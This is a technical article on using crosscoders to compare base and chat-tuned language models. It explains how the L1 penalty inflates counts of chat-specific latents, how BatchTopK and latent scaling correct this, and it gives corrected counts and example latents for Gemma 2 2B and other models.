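Both studies presented their results as preliminary. The results suggested that chat tuning leaves nearly all features in place, removes a few and adds a few, and that a crosscoder can list these changes. This reading assumes that if a latent has a near-zero decoder vector for one model, that model lacks the concept.

The reverse claim is easier to defend. If the base model lacks a concept, training should shrink the base vector for it towards zero, because the vector adds to the penalty without improving the reconstruction. But counting new features also requires knowing that the vector shrinks *only* when the concept is missing. The three-peaked histogram can't show this, because the relative decoder norm is computed from the crosscoder's weights alone, without checking the base model's activations. Lindsey and colleagues also found three peaks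 when they compared activations before and after a processing step within a single model, so the pattern is not specific to chat tuning.

*Using Crosscoders for Diffing Base and Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2024), a second replication on Gemma 2 2B from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, included an early version of a more direct check. For each latent, the researchers fitted a single number that scales its contribution to best reconstruct the base model's activations, and took the negative logarithm as a score of "base uselessness". Latents that scored above 4 seemed very easy to interpret. If the logarithm is the natural one, their best contribution to the base model was less than 2 percent of full strength. This was evidence, beyond decoder length, that some of the apparently new latents were new. Minder and colleagues later showed that for many others, including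 in Kissane and colleagues' crosscoder, the L1 penalty had produced a short base vector for a concept that the base model did have.

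## How the training loss makes shared features look new

The crosscoders in the last section all had an L1 penalty on decoder length. Minder and colleagues describe two ways this penalty can leave a latent with no base vector even though the base model has the concept. In complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a base vector that would have improved the reconstruction. In latent decoupling, one latent represents the concept in the chat model while other latents represent it in the base model. Either way, the relative decoder norm is near 1 and the latent counts as chat-only.

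### Complete shrinkage

Minder and colleagues explain complete shrinkage in words, but a simplified loss shows where the zero comes from. Suppose a concept has one direction in each model, and no other latent overlaps with it. On the tokens where it appears, its strength is $s_b$ in the base model's activations and $s_c$ in the chat model's. The latent for this concept contributes an amount $b = f\,\|d^{\text{base}}\|$ to the base reconstruction and $c = f\,\|d^{\text{chat}}\|$ to the chat reconstruction. The loss on such a token is

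$$\mathcal{L} = (s_b - b)^2 + (s_c - c)^2 + \lambda\,(b + c).$$

No term contains both $b$ and $c$, so we can minimise over each one separately. The derivative with respect to $b$ is $-2(s_b - b) + \lambda$, which is zero at $b = s_b - \lambda/2$. If $s_b$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$, this value is negative. A length can't be negative, so the best choice is zero:

$$b = \max(0,\ s_b - \lambda/2), \qquad c = \max(0,\ s_c - \lambda/2).$$

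With a penalty weight of $\lambda$ = 0.8, a chat strength of 1.0 and a base strength of 0.4 each shrink by 0.4, so the chat component falls to 0.6 and the base component to exactly 0. The loss is then 0.16 + 0.16 for the two errors plus 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 for the penalty, or 0.80 in total. Keeping half of the base strength ($b$ = 0.2) would reduce the error by 0.12 but raise the penalty by 0.16, for a total of 0.84.

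In this example, the concept is 40 percent as strong in the base model as in the chat model. Vectors with lengths in that proportion would score 0.8, which is outside the chat-only band, but the trained latent scores 1. The next table repeats the calculation for other base strengths, with the chat strength held at 1.0.

| Base strength | Score without a penalty | Learned base component | Learned chat component | Score with $\lambda$ = 0.8 |
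|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.92 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.50 |

The penalty distorts the score even when it doesn't remove the base vector. With these numbers, any concept with a base strength of up to 0.52 gets the chat-only label, including one half as strong in the base model as in the chat model. Without a penalty, the limit would be 0.2. A concept 80 percent as strong in the base model drops out of the shared band. A penalty of 0.8 is convenient for arithmetic but large for a concept of strength 1. At $\lambda$ = 0.2 the limit is 0.28, so the distortion in a real crosscoder depends on how strong its features are compared with the penalty.

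The shrinkage in ordinary SAEs is a milder form of this problem, because a latent that is zeroed on a token where its feature is weak can still be active on other tokens. In a crosscoder, the penalty also acts on the decoder vectors, and each latent uses the same base decoder vector for every token. If the penalty shrinks that vector to zero, the latent contributes nothing to the base reconstruction, even on tokens where the concept is strong in the base model.

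When strengths vary between tokens, whether the base vector stays at zero depends on the part of the base activation that no other latent explains, averaged over tokens with the latent's activation as the weight. If this average has length at most $\lambda/2$, adding a short base vector would raise the training loss. A few tokens with a strong base component can therefore make the base vector nonzero, provided the latent is also strongly active on them. If the base vector stays at zero, the concept's share of the base activation ends up in the reconstruction error.

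### Latent decoupling

Latent decoupling follows from how the L1 penalty sums decoder lengths. As noted earlier, one shared latent incurs the same penalty as a base-only and a chat-only latent together. The reconstructions are also identical, so the L1 loss is the same for both solutions, even though the pair needs two active latents and the shared latent needs only one.

If a concept is active on exactly the same tokens in both models, a shared latent still has the practical advantage of taking up one place in the dictionary instead of two. But when the tokens only partly overlap, the more general case that Minder and colleagues describe, saving space favors separate latents for each model. Say a refusal concept of strength 1 is active in both models on 100 tokens, in the chat model alone on another 40, and in the base model alone on 20. The most readable solution has three latents, one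 for each group. The crosscoder can also cover all the tokens with two, using a chat-only latent on the chat model's 140 tokens and a base-only latent on the base model's 120.

| | Shared + chat-only + base-only | Chat-only + base-only |
|---|---|---|
| Places in the dictionary | 3 | 2 |
| Total L1 penalty | 260$\lambda$ | 260$\lambda$ |
| Active latents, summed over the 160 tokens | 160 | 260 |

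Both solutions reconstruct the activations perfectly and have the same loss, but the two-latent solution leaves a latent free for another concept. Training can therefore favor that solution when an L1 crosscoder has too few latents. The chat-only latent in that solution has a base vector of length zero and a score of 1, even though the base model lacks the concept on only 40 of the 140 tokens where the latent is active.

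Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B and found 109 pairs in which a chat-only latent and a base-only latent had nearly parallel vectors.

Their proposed replacement is the BatchTopK crosscoder, which has no penalty on length. For a batch of $n$ tokens, it multiplies each activation by the summed lengths of the latent's two decoder vectors, keeps the activations with the $nk$ largest products and sets the rest to zero. Here $k$ is the intended average number of active latents per token. In the refusal example, the two-latent solution uses 260 of the $nk$ places and the three-latent solution uses 160, which leaves 100 more for other concepts. The BatchTopK loss therefore favours the shared latent as long as the dictionary has room for it. It also has no term that would reduce a base strength of 0.4 to zero. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), a later method for comparing models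 after narrow fine-tuning, uses BatchTopK and cites shrinkage and decoupling as the reasons.

### Why the penalty favours one-sided latents

Both problems arise because the penalty adds the lengths of the two decoder vectors. The alternative is to stack the vectors into one and use its length, which makes the penalty $\lambda\sqrt{b^2 + c^2}$ in the simplified loss.

Under this penalty, the pair of strengths (0.4, 1.0) shrinks without changing direction. Its length falls by $\lambda/2$, from 1.077 to 0.677, which leaves a base component of about 0.25 and a chat component of about 0.63. Both are too small, but their ratio is still 0.4 and the score is still 0.8.

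The difference shows up in the cost of making the base vector slightly longer. With summed lengths, each additional unit of $b$ adds $\lambda$ to the penalty, however short the vector already is. With the stacked vector, an additional unit adds

$$\lambda\,\frac{b}{\sqrt{b^2 + c^2}},$$

which approaches zero as $b$ does. A summed penalty therefore pushes on a short base vector just as hard as on a long one until nothing remains, whereas the push from a stacked penalty fades away. Minder and colleagues plot the two functions with their gradients and come to the same conclusion: the sum drives the shorter of the two vectors, often the base model's, towards zero. Stacking also rules out the tie behind latent decoupling, since two one-sided latents then cost more than one shared latent.

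The constant push is useful, though, so stacking is not an easy fix. Even if the base model lacks a concept entirely, its activations will match the latent slightly, by chance or because a related feature is active on the same tokens. A stacked penalty would leave the latent with a short base vector for this match, which probably helps explain why Mishra-Sharma and colleagues get no model-specific latents with the stacked version. The sum removes these small matches, but it just as readily removes a weak concept that the base model does have, and no value of $\lambda$ can separate the two when they are equally strong.

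Lindsey and colleagues saw three clear peaks in the histogram of decoder lengths. Complete shrinkage could produce a peak at the edge without any new features, because it reduces base components of many different sizes to exactly zero, giving their latents a score of 1. Features that really are exclusive produce the same peak. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues generated synthetic activations with a known set of exclusive features, the L1 crosscoder also produced three peaks.

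### Competition for places in the dictionary

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive latents in Claude-like models were active about ten times as often as shared ones and were harder to interpret. They attribute this to competition for places in the dictionary, which favors shared latents because each one reduces the error in two models at once.

The simplified loss lets us calculate the advantage. Without a latent, a concept of strength $s$ in one model adds $s^2$ to the error. With its best latent, the error and penalty together come to $\lambda s - \lambda^2/4$. The latent therefore saves

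$$s^2 - \lambda s + \frac{\lambda^2}{4} = \left(s - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2.$$

For a concept with a strength of 1 and a penalty of 0.8, a latent lowers the training loss by 0.36 per token. If the concept is equally strong in both models, a shared latent lowers the loss by 0.72 per token.

Training can favor a shared latent over an exclusive one that helps the chat model more. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model and an exclusive one that reduces it by 1.0 in the chat model alone. Because the training loss adds the two models together, the shared latent reduces the total by 1.2 and the exclusive one by 1.0, so training favors the shared latent if there is room for only one. Their example concerns the BatchTopK crosscoder, which keeps only the strongest latents in a batch, so the preference doesn't depend on an L1 penalty.

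To make up the difference, an exclusive latent whose concept is as strong as the shared one has to be active twice as often. The gap in the real models is tenfold, so competition between single concepts can't explain all of it. Mixing several concepts in one latent could explain the rest.

Neither toy model behind this explanation covers a dictionary with fewer latents than features, which is where the explanation should apply most strongly and where Mishra-Sharma and colleagues place real models. Even the more crowded dictionary had 1,024 latents for 700 features (500 shared and 100 exclusive to each model), so each feature could in principle have had its own latent.

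Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, did include dictionaries that small. Their synthetic activations came from 2,048 concepts, with about 51 exclusive to each of two models. They trained three kinds of BatchTopK crosscoder on 800 million pairs of activations, and all three learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones. This is good evidence that crosscoders favour shared concepts even without an L1 penalty. However, they also applied a random linear transformation and a shift to the second model's concept vectors, to imitate models with different architectures. A chat model's directions are usually much closer to its base model's, so the delay may not be the same size for chat tuning.

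The high activity of exclusive latents is less general than the preference for shared ones. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its subnetworks, with a dense model, which uses the whole network for every token. The mixture-of-experts model's exclusive latents were active more often than the shared ones, but the dense model's were active less often. Competition for places should affect both sides in the same way, so something about the models must also matter. The crosscoder also found many more exclusive latents for the dense model than for the mixture-of-experts model, and the histogram had no clear division into three groups.

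### Equal numbers on both sides

The Claude-like models always had nearly as many latents exclusive to the base model as to the fine-tuned model, and competition doesn't explain why. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues could make these latents less active by setting aside some of the dictionary for shared features, but the numbers stayed nearly equal. The exclusive latents that they could interpret also responded to similar contexts in the two models, such as chatbot behaviour.

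Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' synthetic test produced equal numbers from features that both models had but that activated at different times. They call the test a crude mock-up and conclude only that such differences could plausibly explain part of the symmetry.

Latent decoupling is a reason to expect equal numbers of chat-only and base-only latents. If a feature activates on different tokens in the two models, the L1 crosscoder can represent it with one latent of each kind without increasing the training loss. A thousand features split this way would produce two groups of a thousand latents that respond to similar contexts, even if chat tuning had created nothing new.

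Complete shrinkage should have a different effect, because it removes whichever component is weaker. In Gemma 2 2B, the chat model tends to have larger activations than the base model, so shrinkage should produce more chat-only latents than base-only ones. The open crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues trained on Gemma did have far more chat-only latents. But they had rescaled the two models' activations to the same average length, which removes the overall difference, although not the differences for individual concepts. The imbalance could therefore come from shrinkage, from features that chat tuning added, or from both.

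The symmetry also seems to occur outside L1 crosscoders. In preliminary comparisons of base and fine-tuned models, Jiralerspong and Bricken found "mirror features", their name for the symmetry Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had described. They could not say why crosscoders have trouble separating features here. A BatchTopK loss removes the tie between one shared latent and a pair, but it can't make a single latent fit a feature that activates on different tokens in the two models.

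### Differences that stay hidden

Shrinkage and decoupling make shared features look new, while competition keeps new features out of the count of chat-only latents. If chat tuning adds a rare feature, a more common shared one may take its place in the dictionary. If the crosscoder merges five new features into one latent, the count goes up by one instead of five. The L1 penalty can also hide a new feature directly. With $\lambda$ = 0.8, for example, a feature whose strength is 0.4 in the chat model and 0 in the base model gets no latent. The number of chat-only latents in an L1 crosscoder could therefore be higher or lower than the number of features that chat tuning added.

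*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* concludes that, with the standard training objective, a crosscoder can overstate what two very different models have in common. Jiralerspong and Bricken's comparison of Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, two chat models from different companies, fits this conclusion. Even in the 500 latents most biased towards Llama, the Qwen vector was typically about an eighth as long as the Llama vector. In the 500 most biased towards Qwen, the Llama vector was typically about a fifth as long as the Qwen vector. Since the two models learned their representations separately, one might have expected at least some latents to have no counterpart in the other model.

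Correcting for the preference for shared latents tends to bring the false positives back. Minder and colleagues tried a BatchTopK crosscoder that chooses the strongest latents separately for each model, which removes the advantage a shared latent gets from being useful to both. As they expected, it produced more chat-only latents, but these were more affected by decoupling, and the number that passed their tests for being specific to the chat model did not rise. Jiralerspong and Bricken got a more favourable result by reserving part of the dictionary for each model. In their toy model, this recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, especially when the dictionary was small, but it usually also raised the false-positive rate. Some of the additional false positives were shared concepts that the crosscoder had assigned to only one model, and others matched no concept.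 They consider this a good tradeoff for safety audits, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. When counting the features that chat tuning adds, both kinds of mistake matter equally, and each candidate latent has to be checked against the base model's activations.

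## Corrected counts of chat-specific latents

Minder and colleagues checked this with a measure they call latent scaling, inspired by Wright and Sharkey's 2024 method for correcting shrinkage in SAEs. It measures how strongly the direction of a latent's chat decoder vector is present in the base model's activations whenever the latent is active. It does not use the latent's base decoder vector, which the training loss may have distorted.

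### The best multiplier

On token $x_i$, latent $j$ contributes $f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}$ to the chat reconstruction. Latent scaling looks for the single number $\beta$ that brings this contribution, multiplied by $\beta$, as close as possible to the base model's activations over $n$ tokens:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \underset{\beta}{\text{argmin}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left\|\beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\right\|_2^2$$

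Multiplying out the square gives a term in $\beta^2$, a term in $\beta$ and a constant. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\; d_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot h^{\text{base}}(x_i)}{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|_2^2\, \sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}.$$

Applying the same formula to the chat model's activations gives $\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$, and the latent scaling ratio is $\nu_j = \beta_j^{\text{base}} / \beta_j^{\text{chat}}$. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models.

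For example, suppose a latent has a decoder vector of length 1 and an activation of 1 on each of 100 tokens. In the chat model, its concept has a strength of 2 on all 100 tokens. In the base model, the concept has a strength of 2 on 30 of the tokens and is absent from the other 70. The chat multiplier is 200/100 = 2.0, the base multiplier is 60/100 = 0.6, and the ratio of base to chat is 0.3.

The ratio would also be 0.3 if the base model represented the concept on all 100 tokens with a strength of 0.6. Latent scaling therefore can't distinguish a concept that the base model represents on fewer tokens from one that it represents more weakly.

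The ratio also overstates how useful the latent is to the base model. The best multiplier reduces the squared error by $\beta^2 \|d\|^2 \sum_i f(x_i)^2$, which is 36 for the base model in this example and 400 for the chat model. The latent therefore explains only 9 percent as much in the base model as in the chat model, which is the square of the ratio, 0.3. This formula nearly guarantees a strong correlation between the ratios and the actual improvements in reconstruction. Minder and colleagues present that correlation as support for the method, but it is better evidence that they computed the ratios correctly than that the ratios measure novelty.

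Even a new feature will rarely score exactly zero. If other features add 0.5 along the latent's direction in both models, a feature with a strength of 2 in the chat model and 0 in the base model gets a ratio of 0.5/2.5 = 0.2. Any test for chat-specific latents therefore needs a cutoff above zero.

A low ratio doesn't prove that the base model lacks the feature, either. Both sums exclude tokens on which the latent is inactive. Suppose the base model uses a refusal direction in the dialogue of novels, and the chat model also uses it after harmful requests. A latent that is active only after harmful requests could then have a ratio of 0. Rotating a feature also lowers the ratio. If chat tuning rotated a feature by 60 degrees without changing its strength, the ratio would be 0.5. "Chat-specific" therefore means that the latent's chat direction is nearly absent from the base model's activations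 on the tokens where the latent is active.

### Telling shrinkage from decoupling

A high ratio for a chat-only latent means that the base model has the concept even though the latent's base vector is close to zero. To find out why, Minder and colleagues repeat the calculation with two other targets in place of the full activation.

The error ratio's target is the part of the activation that all the other latents fail to reconstruct. If the L1 penalty removed a useful base vector (complete shrinkage), the concept will still be in this remainder. The reconstruction ratio's target is the crosscoder's reconstruction. If other latents represent the concept in the base model (latent decoupling), the concept will appear in that reconstruction.

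The two examples from the last section illustrate this. In the shrinkage example, a concept had a strength of 1.0 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, and the penalty reduced these strengths to 0.6 and 0. In the decoupling example, a chat-only latent was active on 140 tokens, and a base-only latent supplied the same concept to the base model on 100 of them. The decoupling figures assume perfect reconstruction for simplicity.

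| Example | Error multipliers (base, chat) | Error ratio | Reconstruction multipliers (base, chat) | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete shrinkage | 0.67, 1.67 | 0.40 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Latent decoupling | 0, 1 | 0 | 0.71, 1 | 0.71 |

In the first row, the chat latent contributes 0.6, so the multipliers are 0.4/0.6 and 1.0/0.6. Their ratio is 0.4, the concept's true relative strength, even though the latent's relative decoder norm is 1. In the second row, the base multiplier is 100/140.

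Minder and colleagues count a chat-only latent as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio below 0.5. Each example fails one of the two tests.

### Replacing the penalty with a limit

The BatchTopK crosscoder replaces the L1 penalty with a limit on the number of active latents in a batch. Suppose a batch has two tokens and the limit is four latents, an average of two per token. If the activations, scaled by decoder length, are 9, 7, 5 and 1 on the first token and 6, 2, 1 and 0.5 on the second, the crosscoder keeps the four largest (9, 7, 6 and 5), so the first token gets three latents and the second gets one.

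After training, the crosscoder replaces this competition with a fixed threshold, so that which latents are active on a token doesn't depend on the other tokens in the batch. The threshold is the smallest scaled activation kept in each training batch, averaged over batches. An additional loss term trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the active ones, which helps bring them back into use.

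Without a penalty on vector length, nothing pushes a weak base vector to zero, and splitting a concept between two latents uses up more of the limit on active latents.

A note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, had already mentioned Top-K as an easy alternative sparsity rule for crosscoders, but it used the L1 penalty to keep the explanation simple. Minder and colleagues also tried a BatchTopK crosscoder that scales activations by the length of the two decoder vectors stacked together, instead of by the sum of their lengths. They found no more chat-specific latents this way. The choice between summing and stacking matters a lot with an L1 penalty but seems to make little difference with BatchTopK.

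### The count for Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder, each with 73,728 latents, on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, using 100 million tokens of web text and 100 million tokens of conversations. They then calculated the ratios on 50 million training tokens. In the last row of the table, a "false" latent is a chat-only latent with a ratio above 0.6.

| | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
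|---|---|---|
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |
| No label | 15,546 | 11,216 |
| False chat-only latents | 2,132 (67.1%) | 1 (0.7%) |

Changing the sparsity rule from L1 to BatchTopK reduced the chat-only group from 4.3 percent of the dictionary to 0.2 percent. In the L1 crosscoder, the reconstruction ratios of many chat-only latents overlapped with those of shared latents, a sign of decoupling. Their error ratios went as high as about 0.5, a sign of shrinkage. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the two groups' reconstruction ratios didn't overlap, and the chat-only latents' error ratios were close to zero.

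The L1 crosscoder contains some chat-specific latents, but the relative decoder norm is a poor way to find them. Minder and colleagues describe five interpretable examples from its 3,176 chat-only latents. When they rank all 3,176 from highest relative decoder norm to lowest, four of the five examples place 2,558th or lower. One of these four, which is active on questions about Gemma itself, has an error ratio of 0.06 and a reconstruction ratio of 0.28 but ranks only 2,686th.

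In the L1 crosscoder, latents with high error ratios tend to be active more often (a rank correlation of 0.83), but the BatchTopK crosscoder shows no such correlation. This adds a possible reason why Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found very active exclusive latents in Claude-like models. Some of those latents may have been shared concepts whose vector in one model had shrunk to zero. This can't be the whole explanation, because model-specific latents are often more active than shared ones in the BatchTopK crosscoder too.

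The base-only group fell from 1,437 latents to 5. Minder and colleagues focused on the chat-only latents and didn't report how many of the base-only ones were false. The drop suggests that most were false, though the chat model's larger activations also push scores away from the base-only end.

### How the cutoff changes the answer

It would be a mistake to treat 134 as the number of features that chat tuning added. The figure still depends on a cutoff for decoder lengths, and latent scaling gives a different count for each cutoff on the ratio:

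| Gemma 2 2B | Below 0.2 | Below 0.4 | Below 0.6 | Below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK latents | 301 | 979 | 2,035 | 3,269 |
| L1 latents | 13 | 201 | 982 | 2,970 |

In the BatchTopK crosscoder, 301 latents pass even the strictest cutoff, more than twice as many as have the chat-only label, so at least 167 of them lack the label. The label therefore covers too few latents in this crosscoder, whereas it covered too many in the L1 crosscoder. BatchTopK has no penalty pushing base vectors to zero, so a chance overlap with other features can leave a latent's base vector with too large a norm for the latent to get the label.

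The relative decoder norm is still useful for ranking BatchTopK latents. Its correlation is 0.87 in absolute value with the error ratio and 0.73 with the reconstruction ratio. Minder and colleagues compared the 3,176 BatchTopK latents that score highest on this norm with the 3,176 chat-only latents from the L1 crosscoder. At every cutoff they chose, more of the BatchTopK latents had both ratios below it.

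The counts rise steadily, with no gap to suggest a natural boundary between new and old latents. A cutoff of 0.2 on both ratios is probably too strict. Of the 15 interpretable chat-specific latents that Minder and colleagues list for the BatchTopK crosscoder, only five have a reconstruction ratio below 0.2. Another, which is active on questions about the model's personal experiences, has a ratio of 0.43. But a cutoff of 0.8 includes latents that are nearly as strong in the base model as in the chat model. Depending on the cutoff, one could reasonably count a few hundred chat-specific latents or about two thousand. Even 2,035 is less than 3 percent of the dictionary, so the finding that most latents are shared doesn't depend on the cutoff.

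The false-positive rate counts a latent as false only if its ratio is above 0.6, but a chat-specific latent must have a reconstruction ratio below 0.5 and an error ratio below 0.2. A latent with a reconstruction ratio of 0.55 is therefore neither false nor chat-specific. The shrinkage example, with a ratio of 0.4, would not count as false either, even though the base model has the concept at 40 percent of its strength in the chat model. More than 67.1 percent of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents must therefore fail the chat-specific test. Only 982 of the 3,176 have a ratio below 0.6, so fewer than a third can pass.

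### Other pairs of models

Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on four more pairs of models. Two pairs are base and chat versions of Meta's Llama. The other two start from models that had already been post-trained. Meditron3 is a medical version of Gemma 2 2B's chat model, and Nemotron is a small reasoning model that NVIDIA made by giving a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 much more reinforcement learning. In this table, "labelled" means a relative decoder norm of at least 0.9.

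| Fine-tuned model | Crosscoder | Labelled | False | Below 0.2 | Below 0.4 | Below 0.6 | Below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | L1 | 2,442 | 1,210 (49.5%) | 234 | 765 | 1,594 | 2,440 |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | BatchTopK | 97 | 13 (13.4%) | 382 | 1,263 | 2,073 | 2,848 |
| Llama 3.2 1B chat | L1 | 1,844 | 1,071 (58.1%) | 24 | 236 | 790 | 1,330 |
| Llama 3.2 1B chat | BatchTopK | 17 | 2 (11.8%) | 137 | 517 | 1,109 | 1,990 |
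| Meditron3 2B | L1 | 246 | 235 (95.5%) | 7 | 21 | 35 | 204 |
| Meditron3 2B | BatchTopK | 0 | 0 | 13 | 55 | 158 | 529 |
| Nemotron 1.5B | L1 | 59 | 58 (98.3%) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 24 |
| Nemotron 1.5B | BatchTopK | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 22 | 127 |

In every pair, the L1 crosscoder labels many more latents as chat-specific than the BatchTopK crosscoder does, and between half and nearly all of the L1 labels are false. This is strong evidence that the problem comes from the L1 loss and isn't peculiar to Gemma. The BatchTopK rates are less certain because they are based on few latents. In Llama 3.2 1B, for instance, the 11.8 percent is two of 17 latents.

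Minder and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 0.0 percent for the BatchTopK crosscoders on Meditron3 and Nemotron, but only because no latents were labelled as specific to the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning could still have added some. On Meditron3, 13 latents have ratios below 0.2 and 158 have ratios below 0.6, so medical training seems to have produced some specific latents that the decoder-norm label missed completely. On Nemotron, no latents have ratios below 0.2 and only 22 have ratios below 0.6. The counts for both models are far smaller than those for chat tuning, as one would expect after narrower training.

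The columns are not fully consistent. In the L1 crosscoder for Meditron3, only 11 labelled latents are not false positives, but 35 latents have ratios below 0.6. The counts by cutoff must therefore include latents without the label, or use a different ratio from the one behind the false-positive count.

Comparing the chat models with one another is also difficult. Some of Llama's template tokens have initial vectors very different from those of other tokens, so Minder and colleagues replaced these template tokens with ordinary text such as "####". Because many of Gemma's chat-specific latents are active mainly on template tokens, this change may have affected the Llama counts. The Llama crosscoders also differed in quality. For the 8B model, the L1 version explained 76.6 percent of the variance and the BatchTopK version 81.5 percent, so part of the difference between their results could come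 from the BatchTopK version's better fit.

### The earlier replication and later studies

To rule out the possibility that the L1 results came from something unusual in how they trained their own crosscoder, Minder and colleagues also applied latent scaling to the one Kissane and colleagues released with *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*. Of its 265 chat-only latents, 17.7 percent had reconstruction ratios within the range that covers the middle 95 percent of shared latents. Only 1.1 percent, about three latents, were within the range that covers the middle half. The error ratios were even higher than in the newer L1 crosscoder, which suggests that many of these latents were affected by shrinkage. A subset still looked clearly specific to the chat model, so the early count was inflated but included some real differences. Minder and colleagues don't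 give a false-positive rate with the 0.6 cutoff for this crosscoder, so these results can't be compared with their 67.1 percent.

In the version published at NeurIPS 2025, Minder and colleagues recommend that others adopt similar techniques. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) still uses the L1 penalty, in a crosscoder trained on a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and on that model's base. The researchers looked for latents that affect when the model writes "wait", a word that often comes before it reconsiders an answer. They selected latents by their estimated effect on that word, then tested them by changing their strength in the running model. Wrongly labelling a latent as new matters less for this purpose.

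Jiralerspong and Bricken judge model-specific latents with a separate exclusivity metric. The exclusive latents from their partitioned crosscoder scored better on this metric than those from a standard crosscoder. The partitioned crosscoder's exclusive latents included a Qwen latent that controls alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's narratives and a Llama latent that controls claims of American exceptionalism.

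*Delta-Crosscoder* reports much higher false-positive rates for BatchTopK crosscoders, but it defines them differently. It tested methods on ten narrowly fine-tuned models and counted a method as successful on a model if it identified latents that affected the fine-tuned behaviour. Two BatchTopK crosscoders each succeeded on four of the ten, which the paper counts as a false-positive rate of 60 percent, while its own method succeeded on all ten. Most people would call these failures misses, and they suggest that a BatchTopK crosscoder can overlook the effects of narrow training, as the empty rows for Meditron3 and Nemotron also hint. The failures don't contradict the 0.7 percent for Gemma, which concerns whether a labelled latent is also present in the base model.

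Latent scaling needs only a latent's activations and a decoder vector, so it isn't limited to crosscoders. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that this raises the question of whether a crosscoder is necessary for finding chat-specific concepts, and they suggest trying latent scaling on other kinds of sparse dictionaries.

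## What chat-specific latents respond to

A low latent scaling ratio shows that a latent's direction is nearly absent from the base model's activations, but not what the latent represents. Researchers study that by looking at the text on which the latent is active. Minder and colleagues examined this text by hand for a small selection of latents and with the help of another language model for a few thousand.

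### Reading a latent

To interpret each latent by hand, they first found its highest activation on held-out text. They then collected samples from five activation bands: nearly zero to 25 percent of that maximum, 25 to 50, 50 to 75, 75 to 95, and 95 to 100 percent. The lower bands help check interpretations based on the strongest examples. If those are all requests for a summary, for instance, the latent may still be weakly active on every kind of instruction. After reading the samples, they guessed at a concept, wrote their own prompts to test the guess, and refined it if necessary.

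The most informative prompts come in pairs that differ in only one respect. To test latent 10925, the researchers put "Summarize the following text" before a passage from a draft of their own paper, and the latent's maximum activation was 100.6. When they replaced "Summarize" with "Critique" and changed nothing else, it was 16.7, so the latent's activation depends much more on the task than on the passage. Latents differ in scale, so these values can be compared only between prompts for the same latent.

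Interpreting latents by hand is slow, and it's easy to see the pattern one hopes for. Minder and colleagues also used an automatic method. They gave Llama 3.3 70B, a large chat model from Meta, 30 examples for each latent, ten from each third of its activation range, and prompted it for an explanation. They then tested whether the explanation could be used to pick out 30 new activating examples from texts on which the latent was inactive. If those inactive texts were random, a vague explanation would be enough, since "something about summaries" distinguishes a request for a summary from a football report. They therefore used hard negatives, which are inactive texts close in meaning to the active ones according to a sentence-embedding model, so that an explanation may have to distinguish summarizing from critiquing.

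They scored the same two sets of 3,176 latents, one from each crosscoder, whose ratios they had compared. In the L1 crosscoder, the latents most affected by shrinkage and decoupling scored significantly lower than the rest, so many of the falsely labelled latents were also hard to describe. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, chat-specific latents scored about the same as the others. That makes BatchTopK latents easier to work with, but it also means a clear explanation is not evidence that a latent is new.

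### The catalogue for Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues describe 15 of the BatchTopK crosscoder's 134 chat-only latents. They chose these 15 for being interpretable, so the list shows what kinds of latent exist but not how common each kind is. All 15 come from the middle layer of one small model, and they do not claim that larger models or other layers would have similar latents. The table shows seven of the 15, each with a prompt that activates it strongly and a contrasting prompt that activates it weakly or not at all.

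| Latent | Responds to | Strong prompt | Contrasting prompt | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70149 | Requests for harmful instructions | "How to build a bomb?" (75.8) | "Why are men so evil?" (0) | 0.22 |
| 20384 | Stereotypes about groups | "Why are men so evil?" (53.5) | "How to build a bomb?" (0) | 0.25 |
| 2138 | Questions about the model's own experiences | "When were you scared?" (57.1) | "When are people scared?" (15.7) | 0.43 |
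| 14350 | False statements by the user | "The Eiffel tower is in Texas" (48.0) | "The Eiffel tower is in Paris" (0) | 0.33 |
| 6583 | Information the model cannot access | "What is the current Gold price?" (52.4) | "What determines the current Gold price?" (0) | 0.25 |
| 10925 | Requests for a summary | "Summarize the following text" (100.6) | "Critique the following text" (16.7) | 0.20 |
| 4622 | Requests for detail | "Give me a detailed recipe of an apple cake" (82.2) | "Give me a one sentence recipe of an apple cake" (0) | 0.08 |

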